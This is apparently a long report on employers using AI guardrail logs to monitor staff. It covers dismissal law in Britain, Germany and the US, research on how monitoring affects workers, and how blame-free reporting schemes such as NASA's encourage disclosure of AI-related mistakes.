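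The California privacy regulations in the table also require a risk assessment when a business systematically observes employees and uses automated processing to infer traits such as their reliability or behaviour. This duty can apply even if a human makes every decision, and it would probably cover software marketed as detecting intent. Separate state civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply California's employment discrimination law to automated-decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A score based on words common in one ethnic group's ordinary correspondence, like those in the Commerce Department's Mandarin searches, could break the discrimination rules even if nobody intended it to discriminate.

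Anthropic's usage policy also limits customers by contract, forbidding them to use its models to rate individuals on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". The wording leaves unclear whether telling employees is enough or they must also agree. The policy also treats disciplining, suspending or dismissing a worker as a high-risk use. If a decision rests on a recommendation from Claude, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it first, and the employer must tell the employee that AI was involved.

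An analyst could probably ask Claude to summarise a log, since the policy exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation from its high-risk requirements. The limit also applies only to what customers do with Anthropic's own models, so it doesn't stop an employer from feeding Claude's blocks into a risk score that other software calculates. An employee who has been scored in secret presumably can't enforce a contract between her employer and Anthropic, although Anthropic could end the employer's access.

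### Dismissal in Britain

No reported case yet appears to depend on what an employee typed into her employer's AI tool. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) found no confirmed example, up to the end of September, of an employer reading such prompts and disciplining someone for them. Employers may still have done so, because most disciplinary cases never lead to a published judgment. The closest British cases concern workplace chat messages.

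When a British employee claims that she was unfairly dismissed for misconduct, the tribunal will usually apply a test from *British Home Stores v Burchell*, a 1978 case. The employer must have genuinely believed that she was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and investigated as much as was reasonable. Dismissal must also have been within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer.

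The telecoms company BT failed this test after someone reported misuse of Microsoft Teams at its Dundee contact centre in January 2025. BT's investigators searched just over three months of messages for worrying language, but did not interview the people who had written them. BT dismissed 12 employees, including Jack Caird, a customer service adviser since 2019. *Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, a judgment of the Employment Tribunals (Scotland), sets out his case.

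The search found three chats involving Caird. In one, he called a colleague an "arab bastard". In another, he posted an email about Islamophobia Awareness Month with the comment "cos thats what this nation needs right now", and a colleague replied "wanna bomb it". In the third, he said he might visit Auschwitz on a trip to Poland, and a colleague joked about bringing back shoes.

Caird's manager showed him the messages in a 15-minute online meeting, asked him nothing about them and suspended him. Two days later the manager recommended treating the case as gross misconduct. Caird had no chance to explain himself until the disciplinary hearing. The colleague he had insulted supported Dundee United, whose fans are nicknamed "the Arabs". The manager hearing the case already knew the nickname and dropped the allegation, but the manager who heard Caird's appeal revived it.

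Caird also said that his comment about the awareness month was a complaint about its length. The log supported this, because he had written "a full month iy" just before the comment. Neither manager who upheld the dismissal could explain disregarding that message. Both also held Caird responsible for failing to report his colleagues' remarks, although BT had never charged him with that or told staff that it could be misconduct.

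The tribunal accepted that the managers genuinely believed Caird had done something wrong, but found their investigation and grounds unreasonable. It said BT should at least have asked for his explanation before starting proceedings for gross misconduct. Caird received £10,926.46, which included a 10% increase to part of the award for BT's careless handling of the charges.

Much of this could happen with guardrail triggers. A classifier can flag a routine security question as easily as BT's search matched a football nickname, and an employer might blame an employee for text somebody else wrote, as BT's managers did.

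Kasam Khokhar and Lynsey Miller lost their jobs after the same inquiry. HR Grapevine's *BT duo accused of 'inciting violence' against colleague in Teams chat* (2026) reports that BT alleged their messages "could be deemed as inciting violence" and, in one case, hate. They had replied supportively to a colleague who described a violent act he wished he could commit. He was angry with a difficult customer according to Reed Smith's *UK employment law update March 2026* (2026), but with a colleague according to PJH Law's *Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc*.

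The tribunal published its decision, *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc*, in February 2026 and found both dismissals unfair. The chat existed partly so that a remote team could vent their frustrations. According to Reed Smith, BT had considered only the words, not their context or whether anyone could reasonably read them as inciting violence. These failures concern the second and third parts of the Burchell test, reasonable grounds and reasonable investigation. PJH Law adds that BT should have considered lesser penalties.

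Illingworth quotes the judge's finding that the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". Khokhar received £26,396 and Miller received £31,553. Vioque (2026) reports in *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* that BT had not trained its staff to use the platform properly.

Under the Burchell test, a tribunal asks whether the employer's belief was reasonable, not whether it was true, so an employer that investigates carefully can win even if the employee was innocent. In *Fieldfisher LLP v Rustambekov* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal set aside a finding that a law firm had lacked reasonable grounds, because the lower tribunal had substituted its own view of the evidence for the firm's. The same appeal tribunal held in *Lamb v Teva UK Ltd* (2026) that flaws in procedure don't always make a dismissal unfair.

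This matters when an employee denies responsibility for a log entry. In *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the employer dismissed a man after concluding that he wrote an anonymous email he denied sending, and the employment tribunal rejected his claim. An employee who denies writing a prompt sent from her account could also lose if her employer had checked the sign-in records and reasonably disbelieved her.

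The test also doesn't set a minimum probability of guilt. In the earlier example, a flag alone meant an 8% chance of deliberate misuse, which seems too low to give reasonable grounds for believing in someone's guilt. The duty to investigate helps because it requires the employer to look for independent evidence, such as a work ticket or the employee's own account, before deciding.

An employer also has to be right about what it accuses an employee of. Ms Chand, who worked for the mobile network EE and had a clean 16-year record, had handled four customer transactions that EE considered fraudulent. She admitted negligence but denied fraudulent intent, according to Solicitors Journal's *Chand v EE Limited*. EE dismissed her for fraud. The manager had not distinguished between fraud by a customer and fraud by an employee, as McFarlane explains in *Dismissal unfair when employer failed to properly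 consider various allegations of fraud*.

In *Chand v EE Ltd* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned a ruling that EE had dismissed Chand fairly. The employment tribunal had found no reasonable basis for calling any of four incidents fraud, but held the dismissal fair because one incident was a serious breach of policy. EE had not dismissed her for breaking the policy, and an employer has to defend the reason it actually had. Chand may still receive less compensation, since EE could have dismissed her for the breach.

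This is the closest British authority on confusing carelessness with intent. If the insurance company dismissed the developer for trying to steal bank details but could show only that she hadn't checked the spreadsheet, it would probably lose. It might win if it instead accused her of handling customers' data carelessly, although dismissal for one careless upload could still be too harsh.

Chat records can also support a dismissal. Irwin Mitchell's *Employee with ADHD dismissed for sending offensive messages* describes how Fujitsu dismissed a software developer, Duncan, after concluding that his messages showed "deliberate repeated hateful verbal abuse directed at colleagues". The tribunal rejected his unfair dismissal claim. According to the appeal judgment, *T Duncan v Fujitsu Services Ltd*, Duncan had disclosed the messages himself in a grievance. Fujitsu based its conclusion on repeated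 abuse of identifiable people, which is much better evidence of intent than a word found by a search.

As of December 2026, most British employees need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. From 1 January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces the requirement to six months and removes the cap on compensation. Until then, an employer that dismisses a recent recruit over one unexplained flag faces little risk of such a claim.

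### Dismissal in Germany and the United States

German law allows an employer to dismiss someone on strong suspicion, without proving guilt. The suspicion must rest on objective facts and be serious enough to destroy the trust the job requires. Before deciding, the employer must do everything reasonable to establish the facts and hear the employee's side. If the workplace has a works council, the employer must also consult it first, or the dismissal is void. A German employer that skipped the conversation with the employee, as BT did at the investigation stage, could therefore lose in court even if its suspicion was strong.

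German courts may also refuse to consider evidence that an employer should not have collected. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed software that recorded his keystrokes and took regular screenshots. The record suggested that he had worked on a computer game and on his father's business during working hours. The court refused to use it because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it installed the software, and it held the dismissal invalid. The ruling doesn't settle whether an employer could use a log of blocked prompts, because such a log is less intrusive than a record of every keystroke.

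In every US state except Montana, employment is at will by default, so a private employer can dismiss someone over a guardrail trigger without investigating it, even if it was a false positive. US law has no general equivalent of the Burchell test. An employee has more protection if a union contract requires just cause, or if she has a permanent government job, in which case the constitution normally entitles her to hear the evidence and respond before she is dismissed. Employers also can't use a trigger as a pretext for discrimination, or punish someone for conduct that a statute protects, such as some kinds of whistleblowing.

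One such statute is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects most private-sector employees, unionised or not, when they act together over pay or working conditions. If the developer used the company's assistant to draft a letter from her team about unpaid overtime, dismissing her for it could be illegal, because the protection extends to preparing for group action. A private complaint to a chatbot about her own overtime would probably not be protected, because it involves nobody else. In a 2022 memo, the labour board's general counsel argued that intrusive electronic monitoring could itself break the Act by discouraging group action, but a successor withdrew the memo in 2025.

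In the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, Congress also barred most private employers from requiring or using lie detector tests, which are an unreliable measure of honesty. An employer may still request a polygraph while investigating a specific theft or similar loss, if it reasonably suspects an employee who had access to the property. Even then, it can't dismiss the employee because of the result without other supporting evidence. Government agencies and some security and drug companies are exempt.

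The Act's definition of a lie detector covers the polygraph and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give a diagnostic opinion on a person's honesty. Software sold as detecting malicious intent comes close to that description. But the Labor Department's regulations exclude written honesty tests, even those scored by machine, so a model that analyses typed prompts is probably not a lie detector under the Act.

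State law may go further. Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors, and in 2024 a federal judge there let a job applicant proceed with a claim against the pharmacy chain CVS over AI-analysed video interviews. The applicant alleged that the software assessed candidates' integrity. The ruling didn't decide whether the software was a lie detector. A log of prompts is also less like a polygraph than video of a face is.

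The federal Act suggests a sensible rule for guardrails even where it doesn't apply. It lets an employer use a weak test to investigate a specific loss when it already has reason to suspect someone, and it requires other evidence before a dismissal. A guardrail, however, usually triggers when there is no known loss or earlier suspicion.

### The UK consultation

The UK government consulted from 8 July to 30 September 2026 on whether workplace monitoring in Great Britain needs new rules. It set out three options and said it could also do nothing.

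The first is a statutory code of practice, with more detailed guidance alongside it. If an employee won an existing claim, such as unfair dismissal, and her employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could raise her compensation by up to 25%. For example, if the insurance company scored its staff on guardrail triggers without telling them and then unfairly dismissed the developer over her score, the tribunal could increase her compensation because of the secrecy. Breaking the code would not be an offence or give anyone a new right to sue, so employees who never reach a tribunal would gain little.

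Under the second option, employers would have a legal duty to consult and negotiate with trade unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring technology. This option comes closest to the government's original promise. It would be weaker than the German system because the employer could go ahead without agreement. Tribunals could award compensation if an employer failed to consult, but would probably not block the technology.

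The third option is guidance with no legal force. It would be easy to update, although the UK government concedes that it may do little to change employers who already fall short.

Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring* expects the government to publish a formal response after analysing the submissions, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. If ministers choose the duty to consult, they will have to define when the duty begins. The consultation paper notes that monitoring is often introduced through pilots and updates rather than in a single launch. A provider might retrain a guardrail and double the number of flags without the employer changing anything, and it isn't obvious whether the employer would have to consult again.

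## How employees respond to monitoring

Employees who know that an analyst can read their prompts may ask different questions, or ask them somewhere else. Guardrail triggers therefore may not show how people would behave if nobody were watching. No published study appears to have measured how employees react when an employer starts reviewing their triggers. The nearest evidence comes from call centres, restaurants, laboratory tasks and surveys about AI use.

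### What workers accept

People object less to monitoring that targets a specific risk than to monitoring of everything they do. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults, 43% supported and 34% opposed employers using AI to monitor how staff drive on company trips. But 51% opposed using AI to record exactly what people do on their work computers. Logging guardrail triggers resembles monitoring driving, while keeping a searchable archive of every prompt is closer to recording everything people do on their computers.

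Many workers can only guess what their employer collects. The UK government's consultation paper cites 2023 research in which 40% of people who suspected monitoring thought it covered timekeeping and access, and 25% thought it covered emails and messages. The paper also reports a rise in monitoring, from one in five employers in 2023 to a third of organisations in 2025. However, the 2025 survey asked managers, while the 2023 research asked members of the public whether they thought an employer had monitored them. Some of the rise may be due to managers knowing more about what their organisations monitor.

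The way an employer monitors staff affects how they feel about it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples covering 17,512 people, and part of the analysis compared kinds of monitoring. The table shows correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Feature of the monitoring | Workers' attitudes overall | Sense of fairness | Sense that it invades privacy |
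|---|---|---|---|
| More open about what it collects and why | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Gives workers more control over it | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.15 |
| More invasive | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.17 |

The correlation of 0.24 between more open monitoring and better employee attitudes is modest. If half of a workforce had more open monitoring, about 60% of that half would have better attitudes than the typical employee, compared with about 40% of the other half. Openness made monitoring seem fairer but did not clearly make it feel less intrusive. Giving workers some control made it seem fairer and feel less intrusive, which suggests that notifying workers about monitoring achieves less than giving them a say in the rules.

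Explaining monitoring to employees has mixed results. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%, presumably a relative increase, such as from 30% of staff to 51%. But Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people thought a heavily monitored company was less ethical, and the most common justifications didn't change their minds. An explanation may help only when the monitoring itself seems reasonable.

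How an employer uses the results also matters. In Ravid and colleagues' data, monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20), while monitoring for safety or administration was not (0.05, from only three samples). An insurer that introduces a data filter to protect customers and later uses its triggers in disciplinary hearings has moved from monitoring for safety to appraising performance. Staff who accepted the filter may feel that the company misled them.

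The consultation paper proposes eight principles for employers, including a clear purpose, information that workers can understand, and a chance for them to question decisions. It also suggests piloting a system with a group of workers and using their feedback to adjust its thresholds. Claims handlers at the insurance company could have pointed out that 35 summaries in a day is ordinary work before the software flagged that number as a sign of danger. These principles are only proposals, and the government was still asking whether they would improve trust.

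### Stress and performance

Ravid and colleagues also compared monitored people with unmonitored ones and found that monitored people were more stressed (a correlation of 0.19), whatever form the monitoring took. The estimate for safety and administrative monitoring was similar (0.16) but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Monitored people did slightly better on core tasks (0.11), but the correlation with overall performance was 0.05, which could be chance. The final version of the study, published in 2023 with 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

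Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached much the same result in a separate analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They pooled 70 samples and found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. Half of the studies dated from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories, so the results may not apply well to a software developer who uses an AI assistant.

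They found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.27 when the system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it did not. It would be a mistake to hide employees' own triggers from them because of this difference, which may have little to do with feedback. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. Workplace studies found more stress in general, perhaps because people had jobs to lose.

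Some workplace studies do find better performance under monitoring. In *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave (2014) followed call-centre staff over time and found that they handled calls better when their employer assessed them more often. But call quality was what the system measured, and Siegel and colleagues cite research showing that employees concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest. Similarly, an employee whose employer counts guardrail triggers has a reason to reduce the count, which isn't quite the same as using AI more carefully.

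### Whether monitoring prevents rule-breaking

Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring can increase the behaviour it is supposed to stop. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey couldn't show that monitoring was the cause, because employers may introduce it where staff already misbehave.

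The researchers then ran an experiment in which another 200 US employees completed a series of tasks. They told half that they would be working under electronic surveillance, and this half cheated more when everyone had an opportunity to cheat.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority figure in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. An employee may put less effort into policing her own conduct if someone else is policing it. AI guardrails could also make employees more careless for the same reason. An employee who trusts a filter to catch bank details may stop checking files for them before uploading, and so trigger the filter more often.

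Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less, which fits the argument for positive deterrence in insider-threat programmes.

The article doesn't give the size of these effects, but Siegel and colleagues' pooled estimate, which includes data from Thiel's team, is small. Across 11 samples and about 2,800 people, monitoring correlated at 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour such as idling or wasting company resources. At that correlation, if an employer monitored half its staff, about 54% of the monitored employees would misbehave more than the typical employee, compared with about 46% of the others. Only one of the samples came from a laboratory, so the estimate is weak evidence about cause, and the data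 on behaviour came from employees' reports about themselves or their colleagues.

There is also good evidence that monitoring can deter people. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 US restaurants whose owners installed software that looked for signs of theft in sales records. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't have it yet. Detected theft fell by about a fifth. Revenue rose by about 7%, which would be surprising if waiters were stealing just as much in ways the software couldn't detect.

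D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) found a similar result for behavior closer to AI misuse. They asked 269 employees at eight companies how likely they would be to misuse computer systems in several imagined situations, and those who were more aware of monitoring were less inclined to do so. The study measured intentions rather than behavior, and people may overstate how well they would behave.

These findings can be reconciled if, as Thiel and colleagues suggest, monitoring deters people when it targets one kind of misconduct and has an immediate consequence. For example, a shop worker may know that a camera will catch her stealing and that she will lose her job. The restaurant software fits that description, as does a filter that blocks bank details and explains why. An employer has less reason to expect an archive of prompts to prevent misuse, because an analyst might search it months later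 for anything suspicious.

### Hidden use and unapproved tools

Employees often keep their AI use to themselves. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they hid it and presented AI-generated work as their own. Almost half said they had used AI in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. KPMG, which helped fund the study, sells advice on managing AI.

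The 57% figure mainly measures whether employees take credit for AI work. An employee can present a report written by the company's assistant as her own even though the employer logs every prompt, so hiding AI use from a manager doesn't necessarily mean hiding it from a guardrail. The answers about public tools are more relevant because the company's guardrails don't cover those tools.

*Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a newer survey that focused more directly on banned AI tools, in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using them. The survey appears to come from PagerDuty, a company that sells software for managing IT problems. The article also mentions confusion about company policies, so some employees may not know whether the tools they use are banned.

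Employees also use AI tools that their employers pay for to do personal tasks. Canadian HR Reporter's *Should it be banned?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 US and Canadian professionals by Emburse, which sells expense-management software. It found that 61% had done so, including for relationship advice (17%) and job applications (18%). Harmonic Security, which sells AI security products, analysed about 1.9 million AI sessions and found that 45.6% of personal use took place on employer-paid plans.

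These employees evidently don't expect anyone to read their prompts, or don't mind. An announcement about monitoring could quickly change that. An employee who has used the company's assistant to write job applications would then have a strong reason to switch to her personal account, especially if the insider-threat programme treats job hunting as a warning sign. She would be switching for privacy, but she might start asking her work questions there too.

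None of these surveys measures how much unapproved use is a response to monitoring. People also use personal accounts because they prefer a different model or their company doesn't offer one. Alex Miltsov, a sociologist quoted by Canadian HR Reporter, says workers often don't know what the rules allow, and he recommends that employers write the rules with staff.

### What a fall in triggers can mean

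Even without knowing how common switching is, we can work out how it would affect a guardrail's record. In the earlier example of 10,000 employees, the guardrail flags 90% of the 10 deliberate misusers and 1% of everyone else each month. Suppose the company then announces that it will use flags in disciplinary cases. The table shows what the company could expect in a typical month, depending on how employees respond.

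| Response to the announcement | Deliberate misusers at the company | Flags on misusers | Flags on others | Share of flagged employees who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Eight misusers stop | 2 | about 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Eight misusers switch to personal chatbots | 10 | about 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Honest staff take alarming-sounding questions elsewhere, which cuts their flags by 70% | 10 | 9 | 30 | 23% |

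The guardrail records the same thing whether the eight misusers stop or switch. If they stop, the company has prevented 80% of its deliberate misuse. If they switch, it has as many misusers as before but can no longer see most of them. The company might not notice either change, because monthly flags would fall only from 109 to 102, and they could easily vary by 10 through chance.

The largest fall in flags, from 109 to 39, happens when honest employees take their questions to tools that the company doesn't control and misusers don't change their behavior. Some of those questions may contain customers' data, yet a security manager could wrongly present the fall as proof that the policy works. The remaining flags would be stronger evidence of misuse than before, since 23% of them would now concern deliberate misusers.

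When misusers switch, the effect is the opposite. Once eight of the ten have switched, the guardrail flags only 18% of the company's misusers each month instead of 90%. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 90 to 18, even though the guardrail is just as accurate on the prompts it receives. An analyst who kept using the old ratio would put a flagged employee's probability of deliberate misuse at 8% when it was about 2%.

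A clean record also becomes weaker evidence of innocence. Before the announcement, about one of the 9,891 employees without a flag was a deliberate misuser. After the eight misusers switch away from the company's assistant, the number rises to about eight. An unflagged employee is still very unlikely to be a misuser, but a thief who avoids the company's assistant has the same clean record as a colleague who never uses AI.

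To tell deterrence from switching, the employer needs information from outside the guardrail. It could announce the policy in some departments a few months before others, then compare their total use of the approved assistant as well as their triggers. The staggered adoption in the restaurants allowed researchers to make a similar comparison. If use falls sharply in the departments that know about the policy while visits to outside chatbots rise on the company's network, people are probably switching. Counting visits by department would be enough, so nobody would have to read what individuals typed. The comparison would miss chatbot use on personal phones, but an anonymous survey might pick up some of it.

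The same uncertainty applies to one person. Suppose the account manager who kept trying to upload customer lists gets a warning and stops triggering the guardrail. She may have understood the rule, or she may now be pasting the lists into a free chatbot at home. If she is using a company-approved tool to prepare her renewal letters, it is much more likely that she understood the rule. If she has no such tool and the letters still go out on time, her manager should ask how she is writing them.

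## Blame and the reporting of AI safety problems

To report a problem with an AI system, an employee often has to reveal how she was using it, and her employer can then use the report against her. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI agent to email a repair estimate to a garage. Picking out one file is slow, so she lets the agent read the whole claims folder. The agent attaches 40 claimants' medical notes along with the estimate. The notes are scanned images, which the data filter can't read, so no guardrail fires. The next morning she sees the attachments in her sent mail.

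If she tells the security team, they can fix the filter, find out why the agent attached the notes and ask the garage to delete them. But they will need to see her prompt and the permission she gave the agent, which broke a company rule against sharing whole folders. If she says nothing, she will probably never hear about the incident again.

Suppose the company has a 5% chance of finding out anyway and gives the same formal warning whether or not she comes forward. Reporting then raises her chance of a warning from 5% to 100%. If she thought only about the penalty, she would stay quiet unless reporting cut it to a twentieth or less. If a guardrail had flagged the email and an analyst was 80% likely to follow it up, a penalty a quarter lighter would be enough. So punishment most discourages reports of failures that guardrails miss, which an employer can often learn about only from its staff.

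Many employees would report the leak anyway because they care about the claimants. But reporting also means admitting to using AI, which can count against them. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less when an evaluator could see them doing it. Evaluators did penalise AI use, marking people down slightly more for three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. An employee who has hidden her AI use from her manager, as many do, would also have to admit hiding it.

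### Errors and reports in hospitals

The best-known evidence on blame and reporting comes from hospital nursing. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight units. Detected error rates were higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, although Edmondson had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. The rates differed more than tenfold between units, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

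Edmondson then sent a second researcher, who knew nothing of these results, to interview and observe staff. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said it was normal to document mistakes and that they were never afraid to tell the manager. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

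Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each one had really made. Some of the better-led units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. The second researcher's interviews make Edmondson's explanation more convincing than the correlation alone would.

The same problem would affect a count of AI incidents. Suppose the insurer's claims department has 40 incidents a year and reports four of them (10%), while its underwriting department has 20 and reports 18 (90%). A director who rewarded the department with fewer reports would reward the one with twice as many incidents, and would teach underwriters to report less.

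Later research on England's National Health Service also found that staff feared reporting. In studies covered by *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, many mental health staff believed the main purpose of incident reports was to assign blame. Ambulance staff recalled a history of blame and punishment but said reporting had improved and they now felt supported. These accounts show why people think they stay silent, but they don't measure how many more reports a hospital would get if it stopped punishing people.

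### Punishment and security mistakes

Employers commonly punish staff who fail phishing tests. CREST surveyed security awareness professionals and found that over 90% of organisations used sanctions of some kind. Earlier research cited in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) also found that punishments were more common than rewards.

CREST then ran an experiment in which some participants lost part of a performance payment if they fell for a phishing email. The penalty led people to fall for fewer emails, but it also made the exercise seem less fair, raised anxiety and increased mental workload. A brief training message reduced mistakes without these side effects. In separate guidance, CREST advises employers not to punish staff at all.

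The experiment did not measure whether people who had lost money became less willing to report a real mistake. CREST acknowledges that some common claims about phishing tests had not been directly tested, including the claim that blame reduces reporting in the long run. A security practitioner writing for ISC2 (2025), a professional association, recalls that staff hesitated to report suspicious emails, which delayed the response to real threats. The practitioner says their behavior changed "significantly" once the security team told them that it preferred false alarms to silence. This is one person's memory of one workplace, so it is weak evidence of the effect that the experiment did not measure.

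Like fear, not knowing what to report or how can keep people from reporting problems. In interviews for *When technology is not enough* (2025), a study of an industrial company, most participants knew how to report a phishing email because Outlook has a button for it. They were unsure how to report anything else, or what was worth reporting. The claims handler might feel safe reporting an agent's mistake but not know whether to report it to security, IT or her manager.

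### Willingness to report AI problems

Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, surveyed employees and executives about reporting AI problems at work. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that about 28% of employees had seen an AI tool at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and that three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour because they feared retaliation. However, 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. HRreview describes the sample as British, but Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) states that the survey covered 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in five countries.

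The two figures can both be true, since most employees did not say they felt unsafe. But an executive who hears no complaints about AI may conclude that nothing is wrong, when some employees are staying silent out of fear.

Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 people in a Romanian healthcare network, 39% of whom had witnessed an AI error or near miss. Those who scored higher on a test of who is liable for AI errors were more confident about disclosing errors (a correlation of 0.49). People who tended to change how they worked to protect themselves legally were less confident (−0.27). Average confidence was lowest among nurses and highest among legal staff.

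Knowing the rules might make people more confident about reporting, or people who already deal with incidents might learn the rules. The survey also relied on self-ratings, and someone who feels confident may still not report her own error.

No published study appears to have linked fear of blame to the number of AI problems that employees report, and public records don't fill that gap. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used an AI model to sort 1,256 cases in the AI Incident Database and classed 286 (23%) as workplace incidents. The database collects news stories, so it leaves out problems like a faulty email that only the sender has noticed.

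### Immunity for pilots

US aviation has the best-known system for separating reports from punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so pilots have a reason to hide their mistakes from it. In 1975 the FAA started a voluntary reporting programme and, within months, arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots, mechanics and flight attendants can report safety problems to NASA in confidence. Each report includes a strip bearing the sender's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes details that could identify anyone before sharing what it has learned. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement, and states that NASA has never breached confidentiality. These protections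 don't cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

A second protection applies if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked competence or qualifications.
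- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The second protection matters for AI use because prompts are logged. Even if an insurer promised never to use the claims handler's report against her, an analyst could find her prompt in the log without the report. She would therefore also need a promise about the penalty.

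The FAA's programme has no comparison group, so its long history doesn't show how many reports pilots would have made without immunity. Denmark provides a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and largely protected the controllers from punishment. In the first year they filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, and the rest of the 980 concerned less serious events. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

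### Just culture

A just culture is a policy that treats honest error, risky habit and recklessness differently, so that people can report mistakes safely. In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the psychologist James Reason set out one way to distinguish them, a culpability tree in which an investigator works through a series of questions. The table applies these questions to the claims handler.

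| Question | What the answer means | The claims handler |
|---|---|---|
| Did she intend both the act and the harm? | If yes, sabotage | She meant to send an estimate and nothing else |
| Was she under the influence of drugs or alcohol? | If yes, substance abuse, with allowance for medical reasons | No |
| Did she knowingly break a safety procedure? | If yes, possibly reckless if the procedure was workable, otherwise a violation caused by the system | She may have known the rule, but choosing single files may have been too slow for her workload |
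| If not, would a comparable colleague have made the same mistake? | If yes, a blameless error, with coaching if she has made similar ones before | Other handlers may share whole folders too |
| If a colleague would not have, was she poorly trained or inexperienced? | If yes, an error caused by the system, otherwise possible negligence | Her training may not have covered agents |

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, an aviation psychologist. The insurer could run it by giving five other handlers the same task and permission screen, without mentioning the leak. If four of them share the whole folder, replacing the handler would achieve little, because her successor would probably do the same.

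David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who has advised airlines and hospitals, uses three classes of conduct instead of a tree.

| Class | What the person did | Employer's response | A version of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Made a slip or mistake without choosing to take a risk | Console her and fix the system | She meant to share one file and clicked the folder by accident |
| At-risk behaviour | Took a risk that she didn't recognise or wrongly thought was justified | Coach her and remove the reasons for the shortcut | She always shares the folder because everyone does and nothing has gone wrong |
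| Reckless behaviour | Knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it | Discipline her | Her manager had shown her last week that the agent attaches the wrong files |

An employer can use the middle category for people who are neither innocent nor malicious. For example, an employee who renames columns to get her report past a filter belongs there if she thought the data was harmless.

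### Objections to just culture

Both schemes depend on what the handler knew and what risk she saw, and her employer has to infer this from the same incomplete record. Reviewers who know that 40 people's medical notes leaked may also judge her more harshly than if the email had bounced. The substitution test reduces this difficulty because it depends on what her colleagues do, which her employer can observe. But it can clear too many people. If all eight handlers in a team share whole folders after repeated warnings, each of them passes.

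Classifying people by their state of mind also gives them a reason to misreport it. Someone who says "I clicked the wrong folder" gets sympathy, while someone who says "I knew the rule and thought it was pointless" may get a warning, even though the insurer would learn far more from the second answer about why staff ignore the rule. NASA's reporting system avoids some of this problem because the people who read a pilot's account cannot punish the pilot.

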